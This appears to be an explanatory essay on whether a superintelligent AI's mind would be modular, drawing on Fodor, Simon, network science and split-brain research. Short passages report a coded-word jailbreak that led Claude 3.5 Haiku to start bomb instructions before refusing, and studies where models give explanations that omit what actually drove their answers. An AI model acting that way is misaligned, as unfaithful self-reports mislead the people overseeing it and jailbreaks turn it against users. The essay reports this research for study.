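# Whether a Superintelligent AI's Mind Would Be Modular, and How Loosely Coordinated Parts Would Behave

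## What counts as a module, and why coordination is a separate question

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. One question about such a mind is whether it would be modular, meaning that its thinking would come from many specialised subsystems rather than from one process with no lasting internal boundaries. A second question is how it would behave if its subsystems worked together differently from those of a human mind. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about whether the human mind is modular, and researchers on artificial networks have borrowed some of their vocabulary. The second question is easy to overlook because a mind divided into parts sounds as if it must also be poorly coordinated.

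A language model doing a sum illustrates both questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that when the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic without any such guide. If so, the process that found the answer and the process that explained it relied on different information.

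The gap also appears outside arithmetic. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) prefaced multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small open models. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 percent of explanations gave the expert's view as the reason. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the expert's view at all, or it may use it without mentioning it. The experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence of some connection between deciding and explaining. *Faithfulness* here means that an explanation matches what drove the answer. The paper reports that a model's own explanations help a predictor anticipate its behaviour more than another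 model's explanations of the same answers do, in all five model families tested. The connection in these systems therefore seems weak rather than absent.

### Three definitions of a module

Whether such a model is modular depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor began the modern debate with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) goes through them:

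1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus turns up, wanted or not.
3. Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps are closed to conscious report.
4. Speed: it takes half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it works.
6. Shallow outputs: what it delivers is cheap to compute and not very specific.
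7. Fixed neural architecture.
8. Characteristic patterns of breakdown.
9. A characteristic pace and order of development.

For Fodor, a system is modular if it has most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation counts for more than the rest.

The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer. A person can measure both, become quite certain that they are equal, and still see one as longer. The process that estimates length uses only its inputs and whatever information it stores itself, so knowing the measurement doesn't affect it.

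The addition example resembles limited accessibility, the third mark, because the steps of the calculation did not appear in the explanation. Limited accessibility concerns what information can get out of a system, while encapsulation, the mark Fodor cared about most, concerns what can get in. The example is no evidence of encapsulation, because nothing in it shows that the arithmetic paths were unable to use information from the rest of the network.

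Fodor held that perception and language were modular in this sense and that general reasoning, which may draw on anything a person knows, was not. Peter Carruthers thinks that reasoning and planning are modular too, which requires a weaker notion of a module. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers works out what kind of module the arguments for a thoroughly modular mind could support, starting from what Carruthers elsewhere calls the word's "weakest and loosest everyday sense", and concludes that modules need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Fodor's kind of encapsulation is "narrow-scope", meaning that a system can draw on no outside information at all while it works. Carruthers keeps only a "wide-scope" version, which requires that some outside information be out of reach, so a system that could consult everything in memory except one folder would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia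 fairly remarks that this makes "encapsulation" a misleading word for it. Carruthers's final notion of a module requires only that damage to it leave other systems more or less intact and that other systems be unable to inspect its inner workings.

The psychologists H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban require even less of a module. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), they define it as any functionally specialised mechanism, meaning one that has a particular job and can process particular kinds of input. A module may still have access to everything, just as an internet search engine does one specialised thing but can draw on the whole internet. They also compare modules to enzymes, which float in a common pool of molecules. Each enzyme acts only on molecules that fit its recognition site, so the cell gets specialised work done without separating the enzymes or having anything direct each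 molecule to the right place. Barrett and Kurzban would rather ask what a system takes in and what it does with it, and they think it unhelpful to ask whether the system "is or is not" modular.

Whether a superintelligence's mind would be modular depends on which of these definitions is used, so two people could agree on every fact about a machine and still give opposite answers. Under Barrett and Kurzban's definition, it almost certainly would be, since it is hard to picture a system that sees, plans and proves theorems in which every part does every job equally. Under Carruthers's, we would have to disable parts of the system and see what else suffers, a procedure that machine-learning researchers call ablation. Under Fodor's, the system's general reasoning probably would not be modular, because a mind that could not use most of what it knew when making decisions would make a poor superintelligence.

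The debate about whether human minds are modular has had a similar problem. *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate* (Colombo, 2013) calls it "often frustratingly fruitless" and attributes much of this to vague terms. *Back to the Fodor-modules* (Beaulac, 2014) objects that the weaker notions of a module are uninformative. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that the two camps describe the mind at different levels, Fodor's in terms of an agent with beliefs and intentions and the evolutionary psychologists' in terms of mechanisms, and that the word should no longer be used without qualification. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) grants that "module" is a mongrel concept but denies that the dispute is only verbal, because empirical disagreements would remain even if the word were dropped.

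Egeland seems right about that, and more clearly so for machines than for people. We can test for encapsulation by giving a system a new fact and checking which parts change their output, and for separability by disabling a part and checking which abilities are lost. An engineer can run both tests on an artificial network, whereas a neurologist studying separability has to wait for damage such as a stroke. In the rest of this report, a module is a part of a cognitive system that does a particular job and can change or fail with little effect on other parts. This is close to Carruthers's sense but doesn't require opacity. Any stricter sense will be labeled with its proponent's name.

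### Measuring how divided a system is

"Little effect" is a matter of degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part, but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good but imperfect walls between its rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows between adjoining cubicles at a rate of 100 within a room and at 1 or 2 through the wall of a room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in any one room will be nearly equal after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

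Simon draws two general propositions from this. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once a room has reached an even temperature, for example, that one temperature is enough to predict the room's effect on the rest of the building. Strict near-decomposability is common among systems that exist, though rare among all the systems one could imagine. A system can also be nearly decomposable except for one component with strong links to almost all the others. In an economy, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them.

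Network scientists have a measure for the pattern of connections alone. They call it modularity and write it Q. Take a network of nodes and links, sort the nodes into groups, and compute

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, l is the number of links inside a group, L is the number of links in the whole network, and d adds up the degrees of the group's nodes (a node's degree is the number of links it has). As Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, explain, the first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect there if the links ran at random and every node kept its degree.

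A simple example is two triangles joined by a single link, which is the smallest interesting case. Each triangle has three links and the bridge adds one, so L = 7. If each triangle is a group, each group has l = 3. Two of its nodes have degree 2 and the one at the bridge has degree 3, so d = 7. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.429 − 0.25 ≈ 0.179, so the two together give Q ≈ 0.36. Other groupings of the same nodes score lower. With all six nodes in one group, Q is exactly 0, because the group contains all the links and would be expected to contain them all by chance. With each node in its own group, Q is about −0.17.

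Fortunato and Barthélemy give 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual level above which the groups are clearly real, so the triangles just qualify. But they mostly warn about the measure's flaws. Random networks can have a high Q by chance, so a score means little unless it is compared with the scores of random networks of the same size. The measure can also miss obvious groups. In a ring of 30 tight clusters of five nodes each, with one link from each cluster to the next, the natural division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs scores 0.888. An algorithm that looks for the highest Q will therefore report 15 modules instead of 30.

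Artificial neural networks pose a further difficulty, because their connections have strengths and signs, and someone has to choose how to turn these into links. Two strong connections may cancel each other, in which case a heavy line on the diagram carries no information. Q also doesn't measure whether parts do different jobs. Two identical backup copies of one program, joined by a thin cable, would score well despite having no functional specialisation.

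### Coordination

Coordination is whatever makes parts act consistently. Its four sources are shared information, shared goals, common control of action, and a shared fate, meaning that the parts succeed or fail together. Parts are loosely coordinated when one or more of these is weak, slow or missing.

The amount of traffic between parts is a poor guide to how well they act together, so a system can be nearly decomposable without being loosely coordinated. A fire alarm adds one thin wire to each room of Simon's building, very little compared with everything that goes on inside the rooms, and it empties the building in minutes. Sharing information also doesn't guarantee that parts will cooperate. Two chess players have exactly the same information about the position in front of them and spend the whole game trying to defeat each other.

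The two properties do have some connection. The introduction to *Modularity*, a book of essays presented on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that when the boundary of a component is simple compared with its insides, the component cannot share all its information, and failures of communication and coordination can follow. Division makes loose coordination more likely, then, without guaranteeing it. All four combinations occur:

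| | Tightly coordinated | Loosely coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided** | A firm whose departments answer to one chief executive and live off one budget | A collection of separate AI services with no goal in common |
| **Integrated** | A language model that uses the same internal concepts whichever language the question is in | The same model carrying on with a dangerous answer after detecting that it should refuse |

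Drexler (2019) advocates the design in the upper right cell. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he objects to the habit of imagining superintelligence as the mind of a single rational agent and proposes a set of AI services instead.

Both examples in the lower row come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Anthropic's researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) became active each time, and only the final wording differed. So what the model learns in one language may be available in the others. In a different test, they used a word hidden in a code to trick it into starting to write instructions for a bomb. The model had detected the danger well before it stopped, but features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and it refused only once the sentence was complete. Classing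 this model as integrated is a simplification, since it uses two parallel paths for addition, but these two cases show that coordination can vary from one task to the next inside a single network.

### Four systems to try the definitions on

The adding routine in a phone's calculator app fits Fodor's list better than most of the brain does. It handles a narrow subject, runs every time someone presses the key, works fast, and produces very shallow output. It is also encapsulated, because nothing else stored on the phone can change the result of 36 plus 59. So even strict modularity is not a sign of sophistication. Shared goals are one source of coordination between parts, but the adding routine has no goals to share. Conflicts of aims require subagents, which are parts with their own preferences and some power over what the whole does.

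A company is one of Simon's own examples of near-decomposability, since employees mostly deal with people in their own department. Its departments are modules on the working definition and on Barrett and Kurzban's, but not on Fodor's, because an accountant who needs a sales figure can phone the sales department. Two companies could have the same departments and send the same volume of messages along the same channels, but reward their staff differently. One pays bonuses out of the whole firm's profits, while the other pays each department for its own results, and its sales staff soon promise delivery dates that the factory cannot meet. Q is the same for both message networks, and so is every measure of near-decomposability based on them.

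The brain provides some evidence for each definition. Injuries can remove face recognition, colour vision or the perception of motion and leave a person otherwise normal, which is good evidence that the brain has separable parts. Those parts do not have brain regions to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that a region once thought to be devoted to faces also responds to cars and birds, and that Broca's area, once assigned to speech production, has a role in recognising actions. Encapsulation is in more doubt. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". They heard "wheel" when the sentence was about an axle and "peel" when it was about an orange. Knowledge of the sentence's meaning appears to have reached the process that identifies sounds. Defenders of encapsulation answer that many supposed effects of belief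 on perception are really effects on judgement, memory or attention, and they have a good case for several experiments on vision.

The last system is a mixture of networks, and much existing software is built this way. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a neural network by itself only outputs words or other tokens. Ordinary code decides what happens to them, for instance by checking each word against a list of banned ones, and a larger product may combine several networks with such code. The boundaries between networks are as strict as the programmers make them, because each network receives only what the code passes to it. Such a system can be more Fodorian than any brain, even though each network inside it may be thoroughly integrated. Whether a system is modular therefore depends on the scale at which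 we examine it.

Suppose one network plans delivery routes using data on traffic and costs, and a second explains the routes to customers but receives only the finished map. The planner avoids a motorway because of its toll, but the explainer has no information about tolls and tells the customer that the side roads are quicker. The explanation fails to match the real process, as in the addition example, but here the wiring causes the mismatch. A programmer could fix it by sending the planner's reasons along with the map. The two networks would be as separate as before, with the same jobs, and either could still be replaced without changing the other. Within a single network there is no such connection to add, so the remedy would have to come from training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores this approach by teaching models to describe their own internal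 mechanisms.

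## What holds the human mind's specialised systems together

People have the route planner's problem too, because the brain processes that make a choice are often not the ones that explain it. Yet shared information, shared goals, common control of action and shared fate all help a person usually act as one agent. It helps to consider these factors separately because surgery or illness can weaken one and leave the others in place.

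### Shared information

Global workspace theory is the best-known account of how the brain's specialised systems share information. In this theory, many processes run at once without awareness and compete with one another. The brain amplifies the winner's content and makes it available to the rest, and content is conscious when it is widely available in this way. Someone who smells smoke while reading can stop reading, shout a warning, remember where the stairs are and head for them, although smell, speech, memory and walking depend on different systems. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes the workspace as a way for otherwise isolated regions to exchange information, and says that conscious thought deals with one thing at a time because competing inputs are suppressed.

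A common exchange also saves wiring. Linking a hundred systems directly to one another takes 4,950 connections, but linking each to the exchange takes only a hundred. The exchange plays the role that consumers play in Simon's economy.

The neural version of the theory places much of the exchange in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In an unusually strict test, its proponents, those of a rival called integrated information theory, and neutral researchers agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, then showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes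 inside the skull.

The results for the workspace theory were mixed. A classifier using the prefrontal electrodes could tell faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy, but only for a few tenths of a second. With electrodes at the back of the brain, accuracy was above 95 percent for about as long as the picture lasted. The prefrontal electrodes gave no sign of which way a face was turned or which particular face it was. The theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the contents of awareness change both times. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts, while ten electrodes in visual areas did. The planned measure of communication between the front of the brain and the visual areas also went against the theory, though an exploratory measure favoured it. Integrated information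 theory failed its own test of connectivity, and the researchers declined to give a verdict. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the workspace theory's proponents have published their own interpretation of the data.

These results count against a particular account of where and when the broadcast happens. As Ferrante and colleagues point out, the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, and theorists could keep it and change the anatomy. The important claim for coordination is that some selected information reaches many systems, and the experiment does little to weaken that claim and may even refine it. If the front of the brain receives the category "face" but not the face's identity or angle, the brain's systems may mostly share summaries and keep the details local, much as Simon's rooms affect one another only through their overall temperature. But people can still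 say which way a face was pointing, so that detail must reach speech by some route.

### Shared goals and a shared body

Chemistry helps keep the brain's systems from working towards different ends. Dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain branch across large parts of the forebrain. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so circuits for movement, habit and planning all learn from a similar signal. Stress hormones travel in the blood, and fear simultaneously changes what a person notices, remembers and is ready to do. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, reports that emotional arousal still seems to be common to both halves of the brain after surgeons have cut the main connection between them, probably because both receive input from below the cortex. These shared influences make systems with different jobs learn from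 what has worked for the whole body, though they don't give every system the same goal.

The two halves also share resources. Gazzaniga (1998) describes a 1982 experiment in which the harder one half of a divided brain worked, the harder it was for the other half to do a second task.

Having one body forces a further kind of agreement. *Modularity and Buzzy*, Sotala's summary of a book by the psychologist Robert Kurzban, illustrates this with an imaginary toy car whose sensors connect to its wheels. A heat sensor drives the wheels backwards at speed 2 and a light sensor drives them forwards at speed 5, so when both are active the car moves forwards at speed 3. The sensors have no information about each other and nothing in the car compares heat with light, but the car still makes a single movement because it has one set of wheels. A designer could instead let the light sensor switch the heat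 sensor off, but then each new sensor would need a link to every existing one.

Adding up the commands works badly for some choices. An animal that averaged passing a tree on the left with passing it on the right would hit the tree, so it also needs some way to suppress the losing option. A person cannot walk towards the kitchen and away from it at once, so even systems that never exchange a signal must settle on one direction. The body also carries information between systems, because once a hand has moved, every system that receives input from the eyes can use the result.

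### Shared fate

The visual cortex cannot reproduce separately from the rest of the body. The genes that build it pass through the same eggs and sperm as the genes that build the liver, so natural selection has had almost no way to favour a visual cortex that benefits at the body's expense.

Biologists use the term "evolutionary transitions in individuality" for the changes by which separate individuals became parts of a larger one. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, bacteria became components of larger cells, and single cells formed animals. According to *Design for an Individual* (Watson and colleagues, 2022), after each transition the parts could reproduce only as part of the whole. Several changes can bind the parts' fates together: a membrane that keeps benefits inside, a trade that leaves each partner unable to live without the other, or a life cycle in which each new body grows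 from a single cell. In an animal with that life cycle, all the cells start with nearly the same genes, and a mutant line that multiplies at the body's expense, as cancer does, usually dies with the body.

Genetic relatedness alone does not explain these transitions. It helps explain why a skin cell works to benefit eggs or sperm carrying the same genes, but the genes that joined into chromosomes were not related, and neither were the bacteria and their host cells. Theories based on relatedness also take as given who interacts with whom, which changes during a transition.

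Once a group reproduces as a unit, selection can favour members that make sacrifices for it, but those sacrifices seem necessary to create the unit in the first place. One proposal is that the environment happens to supply the first groups. Microbes form mats around separate reed stems, and mats that do well colonise vacant stems, so traits that help a whole mat can spread. Some of those traits hold the mat together, and eventually the microbes no longer need the reeds. Watson and colleagues object that the microbes might just as well evolve to disperse. They hypothesise instead that a new individual forms under the same conditions that let a neural network learn a function that doesn't break down into separate contributions from its inputs. The simplest example is a function whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so switching one input on may turn the output on or off,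 depending on the other input.

The hypothesis is untested as a general account, but shared fate matters whether or not the hypothesis is true. Although shared fate doesn't coordinate the parts directly, it explains why the other links exist. Natural selection could build common reward signals and connecting fibres only because the parts succeeded or failed together.

### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

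Epilepsy surgery has shown what happens when one of these links is cut and the others remain. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres joining the two hemispheres. The patient still has one body, one bloodstream, one set of genes and the connections below the cortex. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) recounts how Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found a way in the 1960s to give information to only one hemisphere. The patient stares at a central point while a picture appears briefly to one side. A picture on the left reaches the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. A picture on the right reaches the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

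Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes Gazzaniga's most famous demonstration. The patient saw a snow scene on the left and a chicken's foot on the right, then chose related pictures from a set of cards visible to both hemispheres. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When the experimenter asked why the left hand had chosen the shovel, the patient answered at once that it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that produced this answer had no information about the snow, so it based the answer on the information it did have. Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter. The answers resemble the language model's account of carrying the 1.

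Many people concluded that each hemisphere in split-brain patients had become a separate conscious agent. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, disputed this after extensive tests on two patients. As the textbooks say, neither patient could compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But both could report that something had appeared, wherever in the field it was, with either hand or in words. Pinto's group concluded that the patients had a single consciousness despite their divided perception.

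In reply, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues offered more ordinary explanations in *Unifying control over the body* (2018). One is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up small signals that the other produces through the body. A patient known as L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 shown to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger numbers and admitted to counting silently until one stood out. Another is that either hemisphere can sometimes steer the same hand. A patient shown "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two words. Shown "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire with a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog. Connections below the cortex might also carry rough information about where things are. As evidence that the hemispheres really are separate, Volz and colleagues cite a visual search task that patients did about twice as fast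 when the display was divided between the hemispheres, an advantage that people with intact brains did not show.

Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that perception is largely split while the control of responses stays largely unified under some conditions, and that the evidence could not settle whether consciousness divides. In a later paper, *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto's group found that one patient could no longer combine visual information automatically but could still do so deliberately, and was unaware of the failure.

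Coordination is easier to study than how many conscious minds a split-brain patient has, and the two camps disagree less about it. Split-brain patients seem socially ordinary and say they feel unchanged, though nobody has observed them systematically outside the laboratory. But *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such conflicts may occur mainly soon after surgery, before patients learn to use the remaining routes between the two halves of the brain. If so, sharing a body and its needs gave the halves the means and the occasion to learn to work together again.

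### A centimetre of fibres

Surgeons cutting one patient's corpus callosum had to stop early because a nearby artery was becoming congested, so they left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared this man, B.T., with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. They expected him to be able to combine what he saw but not what he touched, because the surviving fibres usually serve vision.

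In one test, an experimenter touched one of a patient's fingers out of the patient's sight, and the patient indicated either that finger or the matching finger on the other hand. B.T. scored ten out of ten in both versions. T.J., one of the fully severed patients, was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand and 4 times out of 30 across hands. She also invented an explanation when her right hand could not arrange four blocks into a square. She said something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then completed five of six patterns.

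Brain scans also support this. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that patients with a partly severed corpus callosum kept widespread coordinated activity between the hemispheres, while those with a completely severed one lost much of it. Fernandez reports signs of unusual routing in B.T.'s brain, and the researchers suspect that his brain reorganised in the six years between the operation and the tests.

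B.T. is one patient, the tests had few trials, and nobody tested him soon after surgery, so the reorganisation is a guess. The other patients are also less uniform than the contrast suggests. N.R. named three of five objects he held in his left hand. The paper scores that as no better than chance, assuming a guess would be right one time in five. Blindfolded patients who hadn't been told which five objects to expect would guess right far less often, so some information may have crossed even in his case. Still, the difference between B.T. and T.J. on touch is too large to be luck. It suggests that coordination does not shrink in proportion to the connection, and that a small channel can be enough when the systems at each end have had time to adapt to it.

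### Failures in intact brains

In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban argues that ordinary minds have similar gaps. In Sotala's summary, natural selection connects two modules only when the connection is useful enough, so information in one may never reach another, and a person can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. In one study, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair on the far right but, when asked why, mentioned colour or texture. Kurzban considers this gap between choosing and explaining exactly analogous to the one in split-brain patients.

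That goes too far, because in a split-brain patient we know which connection is missing and which hemisphere had the information. The shoppers' brains may have held no record that position had influenced the choice, in which case no barrier between modules was hiding it. A commenter on the summary makes a related objection to the argument from contradictory beliefs. A single database can hold conflicting statements on different lines, so contradictions are evidence of separate modules only if each module keeps its own contents consistent. People's beliefs may conflict because nothing has ever compared them.

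Weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement, looks like a conflict between subagents with different goals, such as one concerned with health and one with sugar, but a single valuation rule can also produce it. Suppose a person divides the worth of any reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a pattern that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. The person must choose between a dessert worth 50 and a health benefit worth 100 that comes three days after it. Ten days before the dessert, the values are 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and 100/14 ≈ 7.1, so the person resolves to skip it. When the dessert is on the table, the values are 50 and 100/4 = 25, so the person eats it. The same rule produces both decisions, so the poor coordination is between the person at one time and the same person later.

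### Neural reuse

All of this assumes that the brain has fairly distinct systems. The main objection is neural reuse, the idea that one region serves many tasks because evolution and learning build new abilities largely from circuits that already do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson with the point that circuitry in one place may still serve several functions, as the face region and Broca's area seem to do. If most regions are like this, the language and planning systems are partly the same tissue in different combinations, and some apparent coordination between parts is really overlap.

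Defenders of modules can reasonably reply that a region might perform one narrow operation, such as putting things in order, that both speech and movement require, so specialisation would survive at a finer grain. They can also reply that scanners average over very large numbers of neurons, so two separate circuits in one region can look like one shared circuit. The patients who lose face recognition and little else show that reuse has limits. But a circuit that serves ten abilities cannot fail without affecting them all, so it is not a module in the working sense. Reuse therefore makes the human mind less modular than Kurzban describes, even if every circuit has a specialised job. It also gives people a source of coordination that separate machines would lack, because abilities that depend on the same tissue cannot diverge far.

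Much of what holds a person together comes from having a human body and a human ancestry. An AI need not have:

- a single body, since one program can operate many machines at the same moment;
- an exchange that makes selected information available to all its systems;
- reward and arousal signals that reach every part, because developers can train components on different objectives;
- parts that survive or perish together, because developers can copy, replace or delete one component and keep the rest;
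- circuits that many abilities have in common;
- years in which the same parts have adapted to one another, as B.T.'s may have done after his operation.

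## The argument that a very capable mind must be divided

An AI could lack nearly everything that holds a person together and still not be divided, because it might have no separate parts. Several writers have argued that a very capable mind must consist of specialised parts, however it comes about. Most of them were thinking of brains, and their arguments may fail for machines even if they are right about brains. Evolution built brains through small genetic changes in animals that had to stay alive the whole time, whereas developers can stop, copy or restart an AI whenever they like.

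### Two watchmakers

Simon's argument is the easiest to check because it comes with a calculation. *The Architecture of Complexity* describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the unit he is working on, so his business prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

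Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either of them adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch without a call 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each unit without a call 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about nine times in ten.

Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, gives the exact number of steps to expect. If p is the chance of a call at each step, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average. Every failed try also destroys whatever is already in place. To get k parts together, then, the watchmaker has to assemble k − 1 parts and try to add one more, and must do all of that T times on average. If S(k) is the expected number of steps for k parts, then

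S(k) = T × [1 + S(k − 1)], with S(0) = 0

and this adds up to

S(k) = T × (Tᵏ − 1) / (T − 1)

For Tempus, k is 1,000, which gives 2,316,257 steps per watch. For Hora, k is 10, which gives about 10.6 steps per unit and 1,174 steps for all 111 units. Hora can make about 1,973 watches in the time Tempus takes to make one.

Simon arrived at his published figure of about 4,000 by multiplying three ratios: Hora must complete 111 times as many units, Tempus loses 20 times as much work per call (100 steps against 5), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. Saltzer accepts the arithmetic behind each ratio but points out that Simon should not have compared the work lost per call. In effect, Simon counted five steps for every attempt Hora makes. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps, so Hora's real workload is about twice what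 Simon's method implies. The method is nearly accurate for Tempus, because almost all of his attempts end in a call.

The correction makes no difference to Simon's conclusion, which is that "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". But the result is very sensitive to how often the phone rings, as the same formula shows:

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Hora's advantage |
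|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | none: Tempus is 5 percent faster |

Below about one call in 5,000 steps, Tempus has the better design, because Hora has extra joints to make.

Chip failures also interrupt AI training, but engineers regularly save a copy of the whole half-trained network and resume from the latest one. Tempus would not have needed subassemblies if he could have restored a half-finished watch in the same way. Simon's parable therefore gives no reason to expect internal boundaries in a trained network.

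Simon's other example is closer to learning. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs only about 500, because each dial gives separate feedback. Standard neural network training also provides separate feedback on every part, even though the parts affect one another. For each weight (a number that sets the strength of one connection), the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the network's errors, given the current values of all the other weights. It then adjusts all the weights together and repeats the process. Each intermediate stage is a complete network, usually slightly better than the last, and no subassembly is finished along the way.

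Saltzer stresses that Simon was explaining which complex systems survive, not advising anyone to design systems this way. Hierarchy has drawbacks that Simon leaves out. It may require more components or rule out a function that the system needs, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. The World Wide Web began with no hierarchy, perhaps because its inventors created it all at once.

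Saltzer also gives a reason for hierarchy unrelated to interruptions. No central office could choose a unique name for each of the 450 million computers then on the internet. So one office hands out "edu", whoever runs "edu" hands out "mit", and the people at MIT name their own machines. This reason for delegating does apply to AI. A company with thousands of engineers has to let them work without constant consultation, so an AI they assemble from components will probably be divided where their teams were. But those divisions would come from how the builders were organized, and a superintelligence that redesigned itself might not keep them.

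### Changing one part without spoiling the rest

Carruthers's argument from design is a close relative of Simon's. In outline, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives it as follows:

1. Evolution builds living things a little at a time.
2. A complex system with that kind of history must consist of parts that can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably modular throughout.

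The argument depends on the need to change one ability without disrupting others. Suppose an animal's abilities are so entangled that improving one has an independent 10 percent chance of harming each of twenty others. Only about 12 percent of improvements (0.9²⁰) would then do no harm elsewhere. With a hundred other abilities, the figure would be about 3 in 100,000. Evolution could hardly improve such an animal, but it could improve one in which each ability had its own machinery.

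Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, reply that many traits cannot change separately and that this has not prevented evolution. Having two lungs is one such trait, because the genes and developmental processes behind it also make the left and right sides of the body match. The size of a brain region may be another. Across mammal species, the sizes of the regions rise together in a predictable way, which suggests that selection can enlarge the whole brain but cannot easily enlarge only the region that would help with a particular problem. *Structural flaws* (2008) also objects to the form of the argument, because a modular mind is not necessarily the best kind, and even if it were, that would not show that it evolved.

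Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the psychologists who did most to launch evolutionary psychology, base their argument on performance instead. Our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby argue that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection favoured a mind full of them. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, adds two difficulties for a general learner. It would have to put all its learning tasks through the same apparatus, either at once, which seems to require modules, or one after another, which would be slow. It also couldn't learn some subjects without built-in assumptions. Language is the standard example, since children master grammar from what looks like too little evidence.

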